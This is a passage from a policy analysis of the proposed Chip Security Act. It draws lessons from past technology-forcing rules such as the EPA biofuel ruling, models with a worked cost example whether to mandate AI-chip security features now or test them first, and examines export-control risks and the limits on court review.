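| EIA forecast | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA forecast | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Congress set its targets in gallons adjusted for energy content, and this adjustment would raise the EPA's 2012 forecast to about 10.5 million gallons. The adjustment hardly matters because actual production that year was only about 22,000 gallons, according to *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013).

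The EPA had said that its 2012 target for cellulosic biofuel reflected "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued, complaining that refiners had to buy credits for "phantom gallons". In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit threw out the target.

In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Williams (2013) wrote for the court that the EPA's method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". Congress had asked for a projection, a prediction of what would happen. The general aim of encouraging new fuels did not entitle the agency to choose a method more likely to overshoot than undershoot.

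The EPA also argued that its forecast resembled the technology-forcing rules that courts had upheld. Williams disagreed, because those rules had put pressure on industries with the skill to respond. He objected that the EPA was instead putting pressure on refiners, who would be fined if cellulosic fuel producers failed, even though the producers had the expertise, factories, capital and chance of profit.

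The ruling was fairly narrow. farmdoc daily (2013) notes that the renewable fuel programme and the EPA's general forecasting method both survived. McGuireWoods' *D.C. Circuit Concludes EPA Cannot Use RFS Authority to Drive Cellulosic Biofuels* points out that the court was mostly interpreting one detailed statute, so the decision should not immediately affect technology-forcing rules under other laws.

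The same court let the EPA keep its overall target for advanced biofuels, a wider group that includes fuel from sugarcane. It saw no great obstacle to producing these fuels and reasoned that any low output was likely due to a lack of buyers, which continued pressure on refiners would tend to solve. Pressure on buyers can create a market for a product, but it doesn't by itself give suppliers the technical knowledge to make it if they don't already have it.

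The court's joke about fining the customers doesn't fit every case. Catalyst firms benefited when the law forced carmakers to buy from them, and Tesla benefited when California forced other carmakers to buy credits. In both cases the suppliers had something that worked, or nearly worked, and carmakers could help by designing vehicles around it. Refiners could do little except buy the fuel, and almost none was available.

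Applied to chips, this reasoning suggests different duties for different companies:

- **Chip designers** write the firmware and control the keys that location checks depend on. If Bill Foster's account in Newsroom America is right, Nvidia believes it could meet the bill's requirements. Designers are therefore in much the same position as carmakers were in 1970, at least for location checks.
- **Resellers** can check their customers and record each sale, but they can't add a security feature to somebody else's chip. Fining them because the feature doesn't exist would repeat the mistake with refiners. Fining them for hiding a sale would not.
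- **Data center owners** can keep chips connected and let inspectors in. Honest owners have some reason to do so if they want to buy more chips. An owner who knowingly bought smuggled chips has every reason to refuse, and may be beyond the reach of American law.

The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, which Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill, partly follows this logic. Under the House text, its requirements would not apply to companies that manufacture chips but don't design them, such as TSMC. The text doesn't settle who would have to comply, and would require the Commerce Department to ask the public for advice on "the categories of persons" covered.

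CSIS warns that if a law forces Nvidia to add a feature, foreign customers may turn to suppliers they consider more neutral. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because of worries about control through embedded software. Cost was another reason, so the example is only suggestive. The threat to Nvidia is also limited while its chips are much better than the alternatives. Still, carmakers in 1970 had less to fear, because foreign rivals had to meet the same limits on cars they sold in the United States.

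The fuel ruling is also a warning about who judges whether a technology is ready. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend the mechanisms it later requires. It might understate what is feasible if it wants to promote chip exports, or overstate it if it has staked its reputation on a new mechanism. Commerce could reduce both risks by publishing its forecast of what will work separately from its decision about what to require.

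### Mandate now or test first?

An invented example helps show what the choice between an immediate mandate and a trial depends on. Suppose a chip feature costs $30 million a year whether or not it works, and produces benefits worth $100 million a year for five years if it does. If it fails, it also does harm worth $200 million in total, for instance because officials trusted it.

A mandate that works is worth 5 × (100 − 30) = 350. One that fails loses 5 × 30 in costs and 200 in harm, which also comes to 350. If the feature has a 60 percent chance of working, the expected value of requiring it now is:

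0.6 × 350 − 0.4 × 350 = 70

Alternatively, the government could spend 10 on a two-year test and then require the feature for the remaining three years, but only if it works. Three successful years are worth 3 × 70 = 210, so the expected value of testing first is:

0.6 × 210 − 10 = 116

Testing first wins by 116 to 70. It gives up two years of benefits but avoids the large loss if the feature fails.

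Supporters of a mandate would object that success is less likely without one, because companies won't put in the effort unless the law makes them. Suppose the chance is 60 percent with a mandate but only 20 percent without one. Testing first is then worth 0.2 × 210 − 10 = 32, compared with 70 for the mandate. The two options are about equal if the chance without a mandate is 38 percent.

| Chance with a mandate | Chance without one | Value of a mandate now | Value of testing first |
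|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70 | 116 |
| 60% | 20% | 70 | 32 |
| 80% | 80% | 210 | 158 |
| 40% | 10% | −70 | 11 |

The main question is whether the mandate itself makes success more likely, but a mandate can raise the odds a lot and still be a mistake. In the last row of the table, it makes success four times as likely, yet the expected result is a loss because the feature will still probably fail. With these numbers, an immediate mandate is worth having only if the feature would then be more likely than not to work.

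The historical evidence is mixed on whether mandates make the required technology more likely to be developed. The 1970 limits almost certainly did, since carmakers and their suppliers responded with many new patents. California's quota helped by bringing money to Tesla, though the crucial battery came from elsewhere. The 1975 truck-brake standard seems to have set the American industry back. The container law did little to improve scanning because it gave nobody a strong reason to improve it.

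Location checks now seem fairly likely to succeed without a mandate, since Nvidia has begun requiring its own monitoring software for some customers. The threat of a law may have encouraged Nvidia to do this, though, and that threat would weaken if Congress rejected the bill. Off-switches and tamper-resistant enclosures are probably much less likely to succeed without a mandate, because few buyers want them. But nobody has good grounds for thinking that a mandate would raise their chance of success above 50 percent, so these features may belong in the last row.

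A government can also raise the chance of success without a mandate. If a research contract costing another 20 raised that chance from 20 to 50 percent, testing first would be worth 0.5 × 210 − 30 = 75, slightly more than the mandate's 70.

The harm from failure matters almost as much as the odds. If the chance of success is 60 percent either way, an immediate mandate beats testing whenever the harm is below 85 instead of 200. Location checks could plausibly fall below that threshold if officials treated them only as leads, because a failed check leaves the chip working and wastes a little money. A faulty off-switch could shut down legitimate data centers, so the case for testing it first is much stronger.

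The example assumes the test is always right, but security testers may miss an attack that smugglers later find. Suppose the test wrongly passes a quarter of the features that would fail in use, and each of those costs 90 and does the full 200 of harm. When the odds are equal, the value of testing first falls from 116 to 87, which is still more than the mandate's 70.

Supporters of a mandate could reply that the government need not keep a failed mandate for five years. If it cancelled the mandate after two years, and the harm built up evenly, the loss from failure would be only 60 + 80 = 140. The mandate would then be worth 0.6 × 350 − 0.4 × 140 = 154, more than testing first. This is a good argument for including in the law a way to cancel the mandate early.

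However, it works only if officials notice the failure. Measuring the exhaust reveals a broken filter, but a tracker that smugglers have learned to fool may produce fewer alarms than before, which looks just like success. Regulators would need evidence from outside the system, such as prosecutions, intelligence about chips in China, and trial shipments by their own inspectors.

Cancelling a mandate is also easier for software than for hardware. A company can remove a software feature with an update, but major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years from concept through validation, according to CSIS, which also says that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. A mandate for a hardware feature could therefore occupy a design team for years after officials had changed their minds.

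### The risk of relaxing other controls

The harm in the example is large partly because governments may rely on a feature that doesn't work. The truck-brake standard had this problem, because the stronger front brakes were safe only if the antilock system worked.

With chips, the temptation would be to allow more exports. A 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee, contains a finding that security mechanisms may allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. IFP similarly argues that its proposed hardware would make it feasible to export AI chips broadly while keeping detailed guarantees about their use. But that hardware still has to be developed, so the argument doesn't justify larger exports now.

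The danger is easy to underestimate because smuggling depends on the volume of exports as well as on the share that smugglers divert:

chips diverted = chips exported × share diverted

Suppose companies export 100,000 chips a year to a group of countries, and smugglers divert 5 percent, or 5,000. Officials expect a new mechanism to halve that share, so they allow three times as many exports. If the mechanism works as they expect, smugglers will divert 2.5 percent of 300,000, or 7,500 chips. If it doesn't work at all, they will divert 15,000. Even if the mechanism halves the rate, exports can only double before smugglers divert more chips than they did originally.

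A government might still accept some extra smuggling in return for more sales and closer ties with friendly countries. It should make that choice knowingly, after seeing how the mechanism performs. The June 2026 text has the timing wrong, because Commerce would send Congress any recommendations for looser export rules within 210 days of enactment, about five months before the deadline for requiring the mechanisms.

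Commerce could recommend waiting, and its recommendation wouldn't change the rules anyway. Congress could also put off this part of the report until the mechanisms had been running for a year or two. The delay would be a precaution with little downside, because looser rules are hard to reverse in practice. The United States can't recall chips that have reached a Chinese data center the way carmakers could recall cars with bad brakes.

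The prospect of extra sales is also one of the best incentives for companies to build the features, so permanently ruling them out would be a mistake. Burga's plan limits the risk by tying extra exports to a certificate that officials could revoke, though revoking it would stop only future shipments.

### Less scrutiny from the courts

Judges improved several of the mandates in the table by making agencies justify them. The D.C. Circuit sent the EPA back to gather better evidence on converters, and the truck-brake ruling led NHTSA to test antilock systems on working trucks. A chip mandate would get much less judicial scrutiny because Congress has largely exempted export controls from the usual procedures.

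The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments, and it allows courts to overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions from these provisions, with two exceptions concerning the procedure for imposing penalties.

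The June 2026 amendment would extend this exemption to the new chip rules. It would also apply the 2018 Act's confidentiality provisions for company information, which could make it harder for outside researchers to check how well the mechanisms worked.

A company could still argue in court that a rule was unconstitutional or that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers, but courts usually interpret such claims narrowly. The company would find it much harder to win by arguing that Commerce had relied on poor tests or ignored contrary evidence, the arguments that mattered most in the converter and truck-brake cases. The June text also has nothing like the Clean Air Act's own provision for lawsuits, which the American Petroleum Institute used in the fuel case.

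The exemption would also leave supporters of the mandate little chance of getting a court to intervene if Commerce recommended almost nothing or granted a waiver on weak grounds.

Despite the general exemption, the June text would require Commerce to publish a proposed rule, ask for comments and consult widely before issuing a final one. But an agency may take comments less seriously if it doesn't expect to defend its answers in court.

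Keeping the courts out has some merit. Litigation helped delay the air-bag rule and the final requirements of the wiretap law, and a chip mandate disputed for seven years could miss the period in which Ansari thinks governments can enforce one. Judges may also be poorly placed to assess secret evidence about how a foreign state attacks hardware.

Congress would have to provide much of the missing scrutiny itself. Under the U.S. Code, the president must already notify two congressional committees before changing the main export regulations, and give reasons for the change. The June text adds regular reports and a quantitative justification for any waiver. These requirements are useful, but the container law is a discouraging precedent, because auditors and members of Congress spent years criticising how it was run while DHS kept extending the deadline.

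CSIS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a feasibility review before Congress mandates anything. NIST has the expertise, and its review would be independent of the chip companies, but not fully independent of the government, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department. NIST also issued the Clipper standard despite overwhelmingly negative public comments.

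A panel of outside experts, like the one that assessed batteries for California, would be more independent. Its members would need security clearances to see evidence about attacks, and they could put that evidence in the classified annex that the June text allows. They could publish the rest, including how many attempts to fool the mechanism succeeded.
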